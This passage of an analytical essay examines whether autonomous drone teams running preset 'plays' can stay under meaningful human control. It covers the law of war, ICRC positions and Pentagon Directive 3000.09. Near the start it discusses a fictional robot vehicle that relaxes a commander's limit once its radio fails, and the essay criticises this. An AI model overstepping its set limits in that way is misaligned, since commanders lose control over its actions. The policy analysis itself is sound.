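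Hepworth and colleagues treat this as a success for "disciplined initiative", the doctrine's term for independent action within the commander's intent. The detour does serve the commander's more distal reason, to save the soldier. But the vehicle relaxed a limit because the radio had failed. If a drone team did the same with the 300 m limit around a protected site, it would be relaxing the limit just when nobody could supervise it. Anyone who uses mission command to defend lethal plays has to settle in advance which limits the machines may relax, and limits that protect civilians can hardly be among them.

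### Deciding before the rush

Before the drones take off, the authorizer of a play can think about what the mission is for and what it must avoid. An operator who approves strikes one at a time may have only seconds to recall these things.

In a chapter also called *Meaningful Human Command*, the philosopher and cognitive scientist Devitt (2023) argues that this matters because training can speed up a soldier's quick reactions but not slow, reflective judgment. When machines act faster than people can follow, operators may feel powerless and avoid stepping in for fear of blame, even when things are going badly. Operators also stop paying attention when machines do very little for hours.

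A play might therefore preserve distal reasons, such as a mission's purpose and limits, better than a hurried operator could. Suppose the commander wants the launchers destroyed but needs a nearby bridge intact for the army's advance. An operator handling twelve requests in a minute could easily forget the bridge, but software that checks the bridge's coordinates before every strike would not. Umbrello (2021), in *Coupling levels of abstraction in understanding meaningful human control of autonomous weapons*, likewise argues that more autonomy can sometimes mean more human control, provided designers make the system as sensitive as possible to the relevant moral reasons.

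Wood (2026), in *Autonomous and AI-enabled systems*, argues that people can control even weapons that nobody can guide or recall after launch. Wood thinks control depends on who sets the rules a weapon follows, not on who takes part in the firing. The person deploying the weapon can restrict the area and the time, describe the targets narrowly, and require several kinds of sensor to agree. An anti-tank weapon that cannot tell tanks from bulldozers might be acceptable at night and far from any construction site. If the user knows the weapon's weaknesses and sets limits to match, the weapon extends the user's will. Wood is more worried about software that recommends targets for a person to approve, because people tend to defer to it and stop making the decision themselves. If so, approving twelve strikes one by one could give an operator less control than planning them together.

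But Wood defends this kind of control by rejecting the tracking condition. If a smart thermostat cools an office to suit its owner while a colleague who gets ill in the cold is visiting, it cannot respond to the reason for keeping the room warm. Wood says the thermostat is still under the owner's control and the owner has merely been forgetful. By the same logic, a drone team could be under control while ignoring a family beside a launcher, so long as the authorizer knew the team might do so. A supporter of the tracking condition cannot accept that, but can still use Wood's limits, because restricting where a team operates can help it meet the condition.

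It is also a little unfair to compare a careful planner with a rushed operator, since an army could give the operator fewer drones and more time. A play preserves only the reasons that somebody has put into it, so an operator who forgets the bridge may still be the only person who notices the family.

### Writing the limits down

Tim McFarland, in the ICRC's *Autonomous control is human control* (2018), points out that people write the software in autonomous weapons. Humans ultimately defined its decision processes, even if a human would follow different ones. But that is true of any weapon with software, however badly designed. To show that people control a particular mission, a supporter of this view needs evidence that someone considered the right limits for that mission and approved them.

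Devitt proposes a way to do this, called an advance control directive. The model is the advance care directive, in which patients record what treatment they would want if they became unable to decide. In both cases, a person makes decisions at one time that guide what others do later, when lives may be at stake. An advance control directive would work roughly as follows:

1. The commander, legal advisers, engineers and other specialists rehearse the mission in simulation. They slow down fast systems and speed up slow ones so that people can follow each decision. For a swarm, they also run many simulations at high speed and study how the results vary.
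2. They decide what the system may do, what should trigger each action, and what it must not do. They also consider harm from inaction, such as an uncrewed vessel passing a stranded boat without helping.
3. They write the directive. It describes the machine and its weaknesses, the conditions in which it can operate, the missions it may carry out, the relevant law, and the commander's goals, values and attitude to risk. It also sets out who is responsible for what, the safety procedures, what to do with damaged machines, and what records the system must keep.
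4. The commander signs it. This person needs an intimate knowledge of the system, including its logic, its plays and the conditions under which it stops. More senior commanders need to understand the main decision points, and would generally accept ultimate responsibility.
5. During the mission, the system compares what its sensors detect with the scenarios in the directive and acts within it. It hands over its records when communication resumes, and the planners use them to improve the next directive.

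For the twelve drones, this would fill several gaps in the original approval. The planners would have to decide what the team does when a bus stops beside a launcher, how it should recognize surrender, and how much risk to bystanders is acceptable to destroy one more launcher. Stating the commander's attitude to risk would also return to humans some of the value judgments that Kozlovski worries about.

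The procedure is even better suited to the tracing condition. A patient's consent counts for little if doctors have withheld important facts. Devitt applies the same standard to commanders, so one who signs on the basis of partial or misleading information does not decide freely enough to be morally responsible. However, Devitt leaves open whether the person who prepares the directive also commands the operation. If a colonel signs the directive and a lieutenant calls the play months later, the colonel may know nothing about the area and the lieutenant may know little about the software.

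Devitt acknowledges extensive evidence that advance care directives often fail to improve the outcomes that matter, because illness develops in ways that nobody discussed. Devitt replies that engineers can restrict a machine to a few functions for which people can plan, and that a machine will not change its mind about the agreement. Restricting the machine helps because it leaves less to foresee, but its inability to change its mind is also a drawback. When a care directive doesn't fit the situation, a relative or doctor can still ask what the patient would have wanted, but nobody can make that kind of judgment for a drone team that is out of radio contact.

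Devitt offers a method for preparing such directives but does not claim that any particular autonomous weapon is justified. The less controversial examples include rules for torpedoes sent to disable a ship and for robots that search tunnels for trapped miners. These cases involve fewer unintended harms or more predictable surroundings than a search for launchers across 24 square kilometers where civilians may be present.

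### Joining planning to design

A good plan is not enough if the drones don't follow it, and even well-designed drones can do great harm on a badly planned mission. Umbrello therefore combines Ekelhof's description of military planning with the tracking and tracing conditions.

At the operational level, planners decide where the weapon may be used, against what, and how much harm to civilians they will accept. These decisions restrict any weapon or soldier, so Umbrello thinks that even a "fully" autonomous weapon never operates without limits. At the design level, engineers make the system responsive to the moral reasons of the people who plan and use it. Planners need to know what the weapon can do before they choose it, and engineers need to know what planners will use it for. Umbrello wants planners to join the design teams, so that armies do not buy a finished product and work out its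 uses later.

Suppose the drone team kills civilians. If the deaths occur in the area the planners accepted and do not exceed the level of harm they accepted, investigators can trace them to the plan. If the team kills many more people than the plan allowed, investigators must look at how engineers designed the system and how commanders used it. If the designers did not make the system responsive enough to the planners' reasons, Umbrello holds that it was not under meaningful human control and that the army should not have deployed it.

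This gives investigators somewhere to look in either case, but they may not find anyone who meets the tracing condition. Umbrello allows that a commander might have a switch to stop the weapon without understanding its behavior, and says that programmers who do understand it could then be responsible and have meaningful control. But programmers who know how the software identifies launchers may not know that an army will use it beside a busy road. When the work is divided between two levels, each group can easily assume that the other has the understanding that tracing requires.

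Umbrello also concedes that planning may be insufficient when a weapon has to respond to changing situations, and thinks this is a greater problem on the ground than in the air, because a pilot on a planned mission like Ekelhof's exercises little judgment anyway and replacing the pilot with a machine changes little. The twelve drones fly, but they are closer to Umbrello's difficult case on the ground because their targets move and nobody has approved each target individually. Human control over the drones therefore depends mostly on their design.

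### What a human subordinate adds

Mission command was made for people. In 2020, the security expert Robert Bunker assessed whether it could apply to armed robots. He wrote that no military theorist had imagined such machines and that they do not "understand honor, integrity or self-sacrifice", according to the Association of the United States Army (AUSA). Of six common principles of mission command, Bunker thought that machines could fully meet only risk acceptance. He thought they could not achieve mutual trust, and he reached a mixed verdict on the other four, which are shared understanding, commander's intent, mission orders and disciplined initiative.

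Hepworth and colleagues agree about trust but now think that machines can meet the other four, at least in a limited, functional sense. They cite recent advances in AI, but they illustrate their assessment with the story of the ground vehicle, which is fictional and which they wrote so that the vehicle makes a sensible choice. The story also does not involve a decision to kill.

A lieutenant ordered to attack people who are surrendering can refuse. A drone team can hold fire only when its software detects a reason to do so. Lawyers can refuse to approve a play and engineers can refuse to certify it, but they must decide before they know what the drones will find.

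A lieutenant can also notice things that nobody foresaw. Devitt cites the battle of Goose Green in the Falklands War, where a detailed phased plan nearly led to disaster for the British. Orders to people leave them room to interpret and adapt, but orders to machines have to spell out many more options, and Devitt does not expect machines to depart from them. Mission command relies on the subordinate's judgment to make up for gaps in the plan, whereas an advance control directive is meant to leave as few gaps as possible. A supporter of plays therefore cannot defend such directives just by pointing to the success of mission command.

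Finally, people can blame a lieutenant, and the threat of blame gives the lieutenant a reason to be careful. Hepworth and colleagues think that talk of a responsibility gap is misleading because a chain of human decisions always leads to a weapon's use. They would ensure accountability at the level of the military unit. But such a chain shows only that people made decisions, not that any of them understood what the weapon would do, and a unit cannot understand it for them. Devitt's demand that specific people answer for a machine's actions is closer to what tracing requires.

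The best reply is that the tracking condition applies to the whole system of people and machines. A drone doesn't need to make a lieutenant's moral judgments if the people who plan, program and supervise the mission can make them. For example, a lawyer might insist on a greater distance from roads, an engineer might program the drones to hold fire when they detect unarmed people, and an analyst might see the field hospital on a video feed and recall the team.

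The reply works as an interpretation of the condition, but it doesn't make the lieutenant's abilities unnecessary. After the approval, people can respond to new facts only while the link works and someone is watching. At other times, the system is only as responsive as the drones and the limits people set for them allow. Ekelhof's bombs can't respond to new facts either, but they take only a short time to fall, while the launcher play runs for up to 40 minutes. The longer the drones operate alone, the more they must recognize for themselves, unless the army can keep civilians and other surprises out of the area.

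### What must be true

An authorized play can meet both conditions, then, if three things are true of it:

- The limits cover the reasons that matter. They must deal with a bus, a new hospital and a surrendering crew, as well as sites on a list. Where planners cannot foresee what might matter, they must restrict the area or the time, or require the team to hold fire when it is unsure.
- The team obeys the limits. A rule against striking near civilians is useless if the drones cannot recognize civilians, or if the software drops the rule when the radio fails.
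- Someone who meets the tracing condition understands both the limits and how the team will behave under them, including in the place where the drones will fly.

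## The view that no lethal play can meet them

Many opponents of autonomous weapons think that planning could never make all three things true, though they disagree about why. Some hold that machines cannot exercise moral judgment. Others hold that the people a weapon kills are owed a human decision, or that it would be unfair to blame anyone for what a learning machine does. These objections rest on different premises, so a play that overcomes one objection may still fail because of another.

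### Judgment and rules

In 2015, the philosophers Duncan Purves, Ryan Jenkins and Bradley Strawser argued that nobody can codify moral judgment, because no finite set of rules would tell a machine the right thing to do in every case. Rules have exceptions, and it takes judgment to see whether a rule applies. An army might program its drones to hold fire when a soldier raises his arms, but a soldier also raises his arms to shoulder a weapon. Engineers could add a rule to separate the two cases, but they would soon need another.

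Purves, Jenkins and Strawser also argued that a machine cannot act for the right reasons, even if it always does the right thing. They compare it to a sociopathic soldier who obeys the rules of war but is unmoved by moral reasons. Most people would be uneasy about a policy of recruiting such soldiers, even if they killed only legitimate targets. The three philosophers accept that other considerations can outweigh their objections, for example if machines made far fewer mistakes than soldiers. A later article, *No Such Thing as Killer Robots*, rejects both arguments and contends that autonomous weapons are not morally problematic in principle.

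The argument about right reasons does not show that a play fails the tracking condition, which requires only that behavior vary with human reasons. A drone that holds fire because it has detected a bus has no concern for the passengers, but it is following a rule that a lawyer insisted on out of concern for them. It may still be bad to be killed by something indifferent, but that objection applies equally to bombs.

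The argument about rules is stronger. If nobody can write down all the relevant moral reasons, engineers cannot program a drone team to respond to all of them. Modern recognition software learns from examples, so it might pick up distinctions that no one can put into words. This only partly answers the argument, because the tracking condition also requires someone to show that the software responds to the right things, which is harder when nobody can say what those things are.

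A better answer is that the condition covers only the reasons relevant in the circumstances, and planners can choose the circumstances. Few moral reasons are likely to come up when drones attack a warship far from any shipping lane, and a short list of rules might cover them. For an attack in a village, the list would never be complete. The argument therefore limits where an army can use lethal plays, but it does not rule out every lethal play.

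An autonomous weapon strikes whatever fits its "target profile", a general description based on such things as shape, heat or radar signature. *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026), the International Committee of the Red Cross's revision of its October 2025 position paper, argues that nobody can reduce certain legal distinctions about human targets to numbers in such a profile. For example, states disagree about what a white flag means. France and Belgium are among the states that treat it as a sign of surrender, while the United States and Canada treat it as a request to talk. Intent can also matter. A civilian who steals weapons from a military base to sell them remains protected from attack, but one who steals them to help the enemy is a lawful target while doing so.

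People also get such things wrong. Heller (2023) objects that critics compare machines with an idealized soldier who perceives the world accurately and understands it rationally. Ray Ramos, who led a platoon of US Army Rangers in Afghanistan, describes a case that seems to support Heller's objection, although Ramos draws a different lesson from it.

Ramos (2026) recounts in *We Shot the Wrong People* that in August 2009 the platoon was twenty hours into a firefight in the mountains of Khowst. Radio intercepts indicated that the enemy was closing in. Snipers with high-power scopes reported enemy movement, and the machine-gun team confirmed it. Ramos authorized them to fire, and they hit the wrong location. Two Rangers were wounded, and one nearly lost his eyesight. Ramos immediately told the commander that the decision and the responsibility were his.

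Ramos thinks software could have helped that day by combining the sensor feeds and flagging contradictions, but that it should never decide to kill in close ground combat. A child crouching by a road may be playing, hiding, injured or planting a bomb. Soldiers infer intent from context. Software compares pixels with statistical patterns, and Ramos does not believe more data will enable it to infer intent as soldiers do.

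The shooting is weak evidence for this, because an experienced leader with good information made the wrong call, and nobody can know what a machine would have done. The case is better evidence for the value of tracing. Ramos knew what snipers can and cannot see, knew who would answer for the order, and could explain afterwards why it had seemed right. The authorizer of a play could do the same only by knowing the drones about as well as Ramos knew the platoon.

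Ramos also concedes that autonomous weapons may work at high altitude, on the open ocean or in structured airspace, where there is little to confuse the sensors. The twelve-drone play only partly resembles these cases, because its targets are distinctive military machines but are on the ground, in an area where civilians may be living.

### A decision about this person

The next objection would stand even if drones made fewer mistakes than soldiers. Asaro (2012), in *On banning autonomous weapon systems*, derives it from the human rights to life and due process. Asaro argues that people have a duty not to let a machine start using lethal force unless a human has first made a considered and informed decision, "in each and every case", that the force is morally and legally legitimate. On this view, approving a class of targets, such as all armed men in a valley, is not a decision about any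 of the men. Shany (2025), in *Programmed to Obey*, also opposes autonomous weapons even if they follow the rules of war better than people do, because humans can do more than obey.

Others object on grounds of dignity. Human Rights Watch's *A Hazard to Human Rights* (2025) argues that a machine cannot understand or respect the value of the life it takes, and that a weapon that selects people by weight, heat or sound reduces them to data points. The ICRC's *Autonomous weapon systems* (2018) reports that the late Christof Heyns, a former UN expert on unlawful killings, called the use of unmanned systems to deliver force in policing an "affront to human dignity". Sparrow made a related argument in 2007, that the least we owe our enemies is for someone to take responsibility for the decision to kill them, and that their relatives are entitled to know who that was and why they did it. He thought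 that otherwise we treat the enemy like vermin.

None of this shows that a play fails tracking or tracing. A drone team might respond to every relevant reason, and the person who authorized it might understand it perfectly, even if no human considered the particular person who died. But the two conditions may not be sufficient for control, so someone who objects on grounds of dignity can add a third. *Ethical and legal case against autonomy in weapons systems* notes that some arguments of this type support especially restrictive interpretations of meaningful human control.

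The usual reply is that ordinary long-range weapons have the same feature. An artillery crew shells a trench several kilometers away without knowing who is in it, and a soldier who has just put down his rifle is shelled along with the rest. Yet few people conclude that artillery is beyond human control. *Robots and Respect* (2016) makes this kind of reply to a later article by Sparrow, which held that autonomous weapons fail to show respect for enemy combatants. It argues that the distinction between these weapons and widely accepted ones is illusory.

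The artillery example defeats any version of the objection that requires a decision about each individual, but not Asaro's version, which requires a human determination each time force begins. A battery commander makes that determination by choosing to shell a particular trench at a particular hour. Whoever authorizes the twelve-drone play chooses neither the exact place nor the exact time of any strike. A landmine is a closer comparison, since someone lays it and whoever comes along sets it off. Sparrow thinks that anti-personnel mines, which a 1997 treaty bans, are immoral partly because nobody takes responsibility for deciding who dies.

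But it is hard to see why a human choice of time and place would matter to the dignity of the people in the trench, who are as anonymous to the commander as they would be to a drone. The choice matters mainly because it gives the commander a chance to find out what is there. If so, a play that responded equally well to what was there would be no worse, and the objection becomes a demand for tracking. Anyone who insists on individual consideration for each victim must also condemn artillery, but the treaty Human Rights Watch proposes would cover only autonomous weapons.

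The complaint about data points has a similar difficulty. Human soldiers also kill people for belonging to a category, and uniforms exist partly to make the category visible. A human soldier can, however, notice that someone in the category is no longer a threat. That is a good reason to want a human present, but it again concerns the tracking condition.

### Blame for a machine that learns

Sparrow's argument about responsibility bears directly on the tracing condition. If nobody can fairly be held responsible for what a weapon does, its effects do not trace back to anyone with the right understanding.

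Sparrow gives two reasons for excusing the programmers. If they warned the army that the weapon might attack the wrong targets, the army accepted that risk by using it. And if the weapon learns from experience, its choices may come to reflect that experience more than the original program. Blaming the programmers would then be like blaming parents for what their children do after leaving home.

Armies prefer to hold the commanding officer responsible, as they do when an artillery shell lands in the wrong place. Sparrow rejects this comparison for highly autonomous weapons. A shell goes astray because it is imprecise, whereas armies buy smart weapons hoping they will be more reliable. Such a weapon differs because the officer's orders influence its choice of target without determining it. The machine cannot be blamed either, because punishment requires someone who can suffer in a way that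 might move us to sympathy.

Sparrow compares these machines to child soldiers. Children can make many decisions for themselves, so the adults who send them into battle do not fully control them, but they are too young to be responsible for what they do. The main problem is that a child or machine, rather than the commander, is making choices and cannot be held responsible for them. Unpredictability matters less, since a child assassin might be a more reliable way to kill a particular enemy than a bomb dropped from a great height. An army that uses such a machine must either leave its victims without anyone to hold responsible or punish an officer for something the officer did not control.

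Champagne and Tonkens, in *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, reply that a person of sufficiently high standing could accept responsibility in advance by signing what they call a "blank check". This partly meets Sparrow's demand that someone should accept responsibility or be capable of being held responsible. But it would not satisfy the tracing condition. A general can sign without knowing anything about how the drones recognize launchers, and agreeing to take the blame for a death does not make someone culpable for it.

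The tracing condition supports a different reply, that the responsibility gap is a fault armies can avoid. If nobody understands a drone team well enough to answer for what it does, the team fails the condition and the army should not field it. Sparrow could accept this, since he also concluded that using such weapons would be unethical. Whether any useful drone team could meet the condition remains in dispute.

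Sparrow's argument is strongest against machines that keep learning and revise their own aims. Engineers can prevent the learning by freezing the software before a mission, so that the drones carry the same program that testers examined. A frozen program may still do something surprising, but the cause was already there when the authorizer approved the play, and somebody could have looked for it. The ICRC similarly considers weapons likely to be indiscriminate by nature if machine learning can change how they function after activation in ways the user cannot foresee. It has the same concern about complex swarms, whose behavior may be unpredictable even if no single drone learns.

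Human Rights Watch sees obstacles to convicting an operator for the unpredictable actions of a machine the operator cannot understand. Treating tracing as a design requirement does not remove those obstacles, because an army under the military pressures Sparrow describes may ignore the requirement.

An army that knowingly fields a drone team nobody understands is like a driver who decides to drink. The officials who approved the team are responsible for that decision, and plausibly for the deaths it made likely. A responsibility gap is harder to avoid when each group reasonably relied on another to understand the weapon.

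### People and equipment

The organizations that campaign for new law take a narrower position than the arguments above might suggest. In May 2021, the ICRC recommended that states adopt binding rules with three parts:

- a ban on autonomous weapons whose effects people cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain;
- a ban on autonomous weapons that target people;
- limits on all other autonomous weapons, including on the types of target, the duration, area and scale of use, and the presence of civilians, along with requirements for human supervision and a way to intervene in time.

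The 2026 paper repeats these recommendations but bases them on the law of war and leaves out ethics and accountability. UN Secretary-General António Guterres and ICRC President Mirjana Spoljaric renewed the call for both bans in August 2026, according to JURIST's *Autonomous weapons prompt renewed push for binding global rules* (2026). On December 3, the ICRC's *Machines should not make life and death decisions* (2026), a post on its law and policy blog, again urged a ban on weapons that target people.

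Human Rights Watch and Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic want a similar treaty, and report that at least 129 countries support negotiating one. Their treaty would ban weapons that inherently operate without meaningful human control, as well as those that target people. Other autonomous weapons would remain legal if people kept meaningful control over them, so neither organization holds that every lethal play is beyond human control. Possible requirements for such control include operators who understand how the system works, predictable and reliable technology, and limits on targets, area and time. The first resembles the tracing condition, and the others would help a team satisfy the tracking condition.

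All three objections are stronger when the targets are people. A soldier can go from lawful target to protected person within seconds by surrendering, falling unconscious or being too badly wounded to fight. The ICRC finds it hard to imagine a realistic battle in which using autonomous weapons against people would not carry a significant risk of breaking the law. It adds that using swarms that cannot recognize surrender or injury may in some circumstances amount to fighting on the basis that there will be no survivors, which the law forbids.

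Such attacks may already have happened. *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules* (Castellanos-Jankiewicz, 2026) describes an incident near Bakhmut two years earlier, in which a swarm of ten autonomous drones killed at least two combatants. The Ukrainian drone maker Alexander Kokhanovskyy said of the selected area, "We just launch it and we know everything will be dead". If that is accurate, the people who launched the swarm understood well what it would do, and the attack could meet the tracing condition. But it would fail the tracking condition, because a soldier who tried to surrender would have died with the others.

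Plays against equipment are easier to defend. In Jacobin's *The Killer AI Robots Are Already Here* (2026), Sparrow says it is hard to get too worried about a modern anti-tank mine that can tell a tractor from an enemy armored vehicle. The ICRC would limit autonomous weapons to "military objectives by nature", such as tanks, radars and warships, because these are easier to recognize and their legal status rarely changes between activation and strike. A utility truck that enemy soldiers have taken over is a much worse target, because a drone might mistake a similar truck full of fleeing civilians for it.

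Mobile air-defense launchers meet this limit. The twelve-drone play would still break another of the ICRC's proposed limits if civilians are present anywhere in the 24 square kilometers, and it may lack the required supervision when the enemy jams the radio link. The ICRC also counts each selection and engagement of a target as a separate attack that begins when a human activates the system, so five strikes under one approval are five attacks rather than one. The authorizer must therefore judge in advance whether every strike the team might make, anywhere in the area and at any point in the 40 minutes, would be lawful. The ICRC believes this is possible only if strict limits keep the number of potential outcomes small.

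It is also hard to separate targeting equipment from targeting people, because launchers have crews. The notes to the ICRC's position paper (2021) quote research suggesting that the ethical concerns could extend to occupied aircraft, vehicles and buildings. Whether they do depends on the objection. Someone who objects to sorting people by target profile can accept a strike on a crewed launcher, since the drones were looking for the launcher. But the strike still kills the crew, so someone who thinks that no one should die without a human decision cannot accept it. Article 36's *Targeting people* (2019) supports a ban on targeting people but stresses that such a ban would not be enough.

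Bystanders are at risk too. In the summer of 2026, a Russian drone killed three Ukrainian civilians at a gas station. In Sparrow's account, the drone's makers had designed it to home in on propane tanks, and the Russians launched it in the general direction of the station. Sparrow doubts that it was fully autonomous, because people had chosen both the kind of target and the station. But the drone was aimed at equipment, and it killed people without needing a target profile for human beings. Restricting plays to equipment does little to protect bystanders unless the army also keeps the drones away from places where civilians are likely to be.

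## The view that the law of war and the Pentagon's judgment standard are enough

The United States and Russia oppose new binding rules on autonomous weapons because they think existing law suffices, according to a March 2026 Reuters report in ThePrint. A commander who sends out a drone team already has the same legal duties as one who orders an artillery barrage. If those duties cover everything that matters, "meaningful human control" is either another name for them or an extra demand that its supporters still have to justify.

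### The case against a new concept

In an August 2018 working paper for the UN expert group on lethal autonomous weapons, the United States explained why it prefers the word "judgment" to "control". An operator may control every function of a weapon and still exercise hardly any judgment, for example by approving by reflex whatever strikes the weapon recommends. People can also put their judgment into effect through automation, so long as the machine does what commanders and operators intend. The United States defended the flexible word "appropriate" in the Pentagon's standard on the grounds that the right level of human judgment varies between weapons, kinds of warfare and even functions of a single weapon.

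Michael Schmitt, a scholar of the law of war, made the legal argument in 2013 in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law: A Reply to the Critics*. Schmitt distinguishes between a weapon that is unlawful in itself and an unlawful use of a weapon, which critics often confuse. A weapon that cannot tell soldiers from civilians may still be lawful in itself, because an army could use it in a desert or an area of open sea with no civilians. Using it in a town would break existing rules.

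Schmitt also denies that the machine must weigh civilian lives against military gain by itself. People can set a cautious limit on civilian harm before launch. Whoever decides to launch the weapon can be held legally accountable, even if no human takes part in a particular strike. The duty to spare civilians might sometimes require a commander to use an autonomous weapon, if it would harm fewer of them than the alternatives.

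Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre were more sympathetic to the phrase "meaningful human control" but defined it modestly. In *Meaningful Human Control in Weapon Systems* (2015), they proposed that operators must make informed, conscious decisions about using a weapon. Operators must also know enough about the target, the weapon and the context to ensure that the attack is lawful. The weapon must be designed and tested, and its operators trained, so that people can control its use effectively. They noted that some people regard meaningful human control as a new legal requirement and others as a principle for designing and using weapons to comply with the law. They also warned against holding autonomous weapons to a standard that ordinary weapons have never met. For example, bomber crews in the Second World War often knew very little about what they were hitting.

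Turkey has taken a similar position in the UN talks. According to a UN transcript, it holds that the references to control and human judgment in the expert group's final report create no standard beyond existing law and do not require constant human control over every phase of a weapon's use.

This position has considerable merit, because many of the limits the ICRC wants, such as those on area and duration, are ways of obeying rules that already bind armies. But Schmitt's answers rely almost entirely on decisions people make before launch. How much those decisions can achieve depends on what the rules on attack require once the drones are in the air.

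### The rules on attack

The rule of distinction requires attackers to aim only at combatants and military objectives, such as an enemy air-defense launcher, and never at civilians or civilian objects, such as a farmer's tractor. The rule of proportionality forbids an attack if the attackers expect it to cause civilian harm that is excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage they anticipate. The test is what the attackers could reasonably expect at the time. If a family was hiding beside a launcher and the attackers could not have known, the family's deaths do not by themselves make the attack unlawful.

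Attackers must also take precautions. Article 57 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, tells them to

- do everything feasible to verify that their targets are military objectives;
- choose weapons and methods that avoid civilian harm or at least minimize it;
- refrain from launching an attack if they expect disproportionate harm;
- cancel or suspend an attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not a military objective, that it has special protection, or that the harm would be disproportionate;
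- give civilians effective advance warning, unless circumstances do not permit it;
- choose the target that endangers civilians least, when several would bring a similar military advantage.

The United States signed the protocol but never ratified it, so Article 57 does not bind it as a treaty, though it does accept a duty to take feasible precautions. Under the Pentagon's Law of War Manual, these include cancelling or suspending an attack when new information raises concern about civilians. The manual also states that the duties of distinction and proportionality fall on people, and that the law does not require a weapon to make legal determinations.

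The person who authorizes the twelve-drone play can perform most of these duties only before launch. Verification is hard because nobody knows yet which objects the drones will find. The authorizer can check that the software recognizes launchers reliably in this kind of terrain, then rely on it as a gun crew relies on a forward observer. Whether that amounts to "everything feasible" depends on what else was possible. States commonly take "feasible" to mean practicable in the circumstances, including military ones. If the radio link works and a person could inspect an image of each launcher within a few seconds, a lawyer could argue that the drones should send the image and wait for that inspection. If the enemy is jamming the link, this precaution is impossible, and the question is whether anyone should have launched the drones.

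The proportionality of a strike can change while the play runs, even if no civilian moves. Suppose the army wants the launchers destroyed to open a corridor for friendly aircraft, and the aircraft pass through after 25 minutes. A launcher that the drones find ten minutes later is still a lawful target, but destroying it achieves less, so a risk to bystanders that was acceptable earlier may now be excessive. The play gives the drones no information that the aircraft have gone, so the authorizer would have to recall the team or have set a shorter time limit.

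The duty to cancel fits drone teams least well. An attack must stop if a problem "becomes apparent", but Article 57 doesn't specify to whom. According to the ICRC's 1987 commentary on the protocol, this duty falls mainly on the people who carry out the attack, such as a pilot who sees that the target does not match the briefing. In the launcher play, software carries out the attack, and the law places no duties on software. An authorizer who sees a bus on the video feed must recall the team. If the link is down or nobody is watching, the problem has arguably not become apparent to anyone.

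Defenders of existing law can reply that the other precautions require an authorizer who expects to lose contact with the drones to set tighter limits. Commanders already reason this way about cruise missiles, which can fly for an hour or more toward a target that may be unobserved. The reply is legally sound, but a cruise missile usually goes to one place that people have studied, while the drones search a whole area.

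Existing law places obligations on states and individuals, not machines. Robert in den Bosch, the Dutch diplomat who chaired the UN expert group, told Reuters in March 2026 that some states think this leaves gaps in accountability that new rules should close. The United States concludes instead that the people who use the machine are answerable.

### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The rules on attack set out commanders' duties but give engineers little guidance. Pentagon Directive 3000.09 fills part of that gap. The Pentagon issued the first version in November 2012 under Deputy Secretary of Defense Ashton Carter (Congressional Research Service, 2026). The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) replaced it on January 25, 2023.

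The directive's central rule is that engineers must design autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons so that the people who command and use them can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over force. The directive does not define "appropriate", and it contains no general rule that a person must approve each strike. The central rule covers both lethal and non-lethal force by guided munitions that can select targets automatically. It excludes cyber capabilities, unarmed vehicles, unguided munitions, munitions that an operator steers by hand, and mines.

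Several of its requirements apply directly to the twelve drones. A weapon must complete its engagements within a time, an area and other constraints that match what the commander and operator intend. If it cannot, it must "terminate the engagement or obtain additional operator input before continuing". If a drone is closing in on a launcher when the 40 minutes run out, it must break off or request input, and if the enemy has jammed the link, it can only break off. In Hepworth and colleagues' fictional story, a ground vehicle exceeded its permitted detour when its message failed to get through. It would have broken this rule if the detour had been part of an armed engagement.

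The phrase "other constraints" could matter a lot here. If the commander intends no strike near civilians, and the engineers have built that limit into the software, the arrival of a bus should stop the strike just as the end of the time limit would. But the directive protects only the constraints that somebody intended, and it doesn't specify how well the drones must recognize a bus.

The weapon's interface must be easy for trained operators to understand. For example, it should show which actions the operator must perform and which the system will perform. It must give clear feedback on the system's status and a clear procedure for switching functions on and off. These requirements would rule out a display that shows twelve green icons when three of the drones have lost contact.

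The directive requires the military services to certify that operators have had the training they need to exercise appropriate judgment and follow the law of war. The services must also review their training and doctrine regularly, so that operators and commanders understand what the system's autonomy can and cannot do in realistic conditions, including when an enemy interferes with it. Whoever authorizes, directs or operates the weapon must use appropriate care and follow the law of war, weapon safety rules and the rules of engagement. The directive therefore places duties on the person who authorizes a play even if someone else operates the drones.

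The directive requires engineers to test the hardware and software in realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts. They must look for unanticipated emergent behavior, a particular danger when drones react to one another. When anyone changes the system after its initial operational tests, engineers must check that the change has not weakened critical safety features. The directive does not settle whether each new plan from an orchestrator is a change that needs testing or another use of a system that has already passed.

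None of this rules out mistakes. The directive aims to reduce the probability and consequences of "unintended engagements" to acceptable levels while still achieving the mission. These engagements include attacks on the wrong people or objects and unacceptable harm to bystanders. The directive expressly does not require the lowest possible risk, which an army could always reach by never firing.

### The two senior reviews

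Most autonomous weapons also need approval from senior officials, first before formal development and again before fielding, when the weapon becomes available for operations.

| | Before formal development | Before fielding |
|---|---|---|
| Who must approve | Under Secretary for Policy; Under Secretary for Research and Engineering; Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff | Under Secretary for Policy; Under Secretary for Acquisition and Sustainment; Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff |
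| Human judgment | The design gives commanders and operators the capabilities they need to exercise it | Demonstrations show that the system, its interface, doctrine and training allow them to exercise it |
| Risk to others | The target-selection logic and planned use take account of risks to anyone and anything that is not a target | Safety measures are in place, and monitoring will catch changes in the environment, the data or the way people use the system |
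| Testing | Plans exist for realistic tests | Tests have assessed performance, and have shown that engineers can reprogram the system quickly to correct unintended behavior |
| Law | Lawyers have completed a preliminary review | Lawyers have completed a full review |

An approved weapon needs new reviews if its algorithms, missions, environments, targets or expected enemy countermeasures change enough that the earlier approval no longer covers it. For example, drones approved for hunting launchers in a desert might need new approval before an army used them in farmland full of tractors.

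The directive doesn't count tests, exercises and experiments as fielding. Formal development begins only at a set milestone in a major program, or after the preliminary design review in other projects. The Swarm Forge test against simulated tanks could therefore have gone ahead without the review for formal development or the one for fielding if the project had not yet reached formal development.

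Four kinds of weapon need no senior review:

- semi-autonomous weapons that have no autonomous mode;
- weapons that defend bases with people in them, or crewed vehicles and ships, against sudden or massed attacks, provided an operator supervises them and they engage only equipment;
- weapons that engage equipment in defense of deployed uncrewed vehicles or vessels, again under an operator's supervision;
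- weapons that use only non-lethal, non-kinetic force against equipment.

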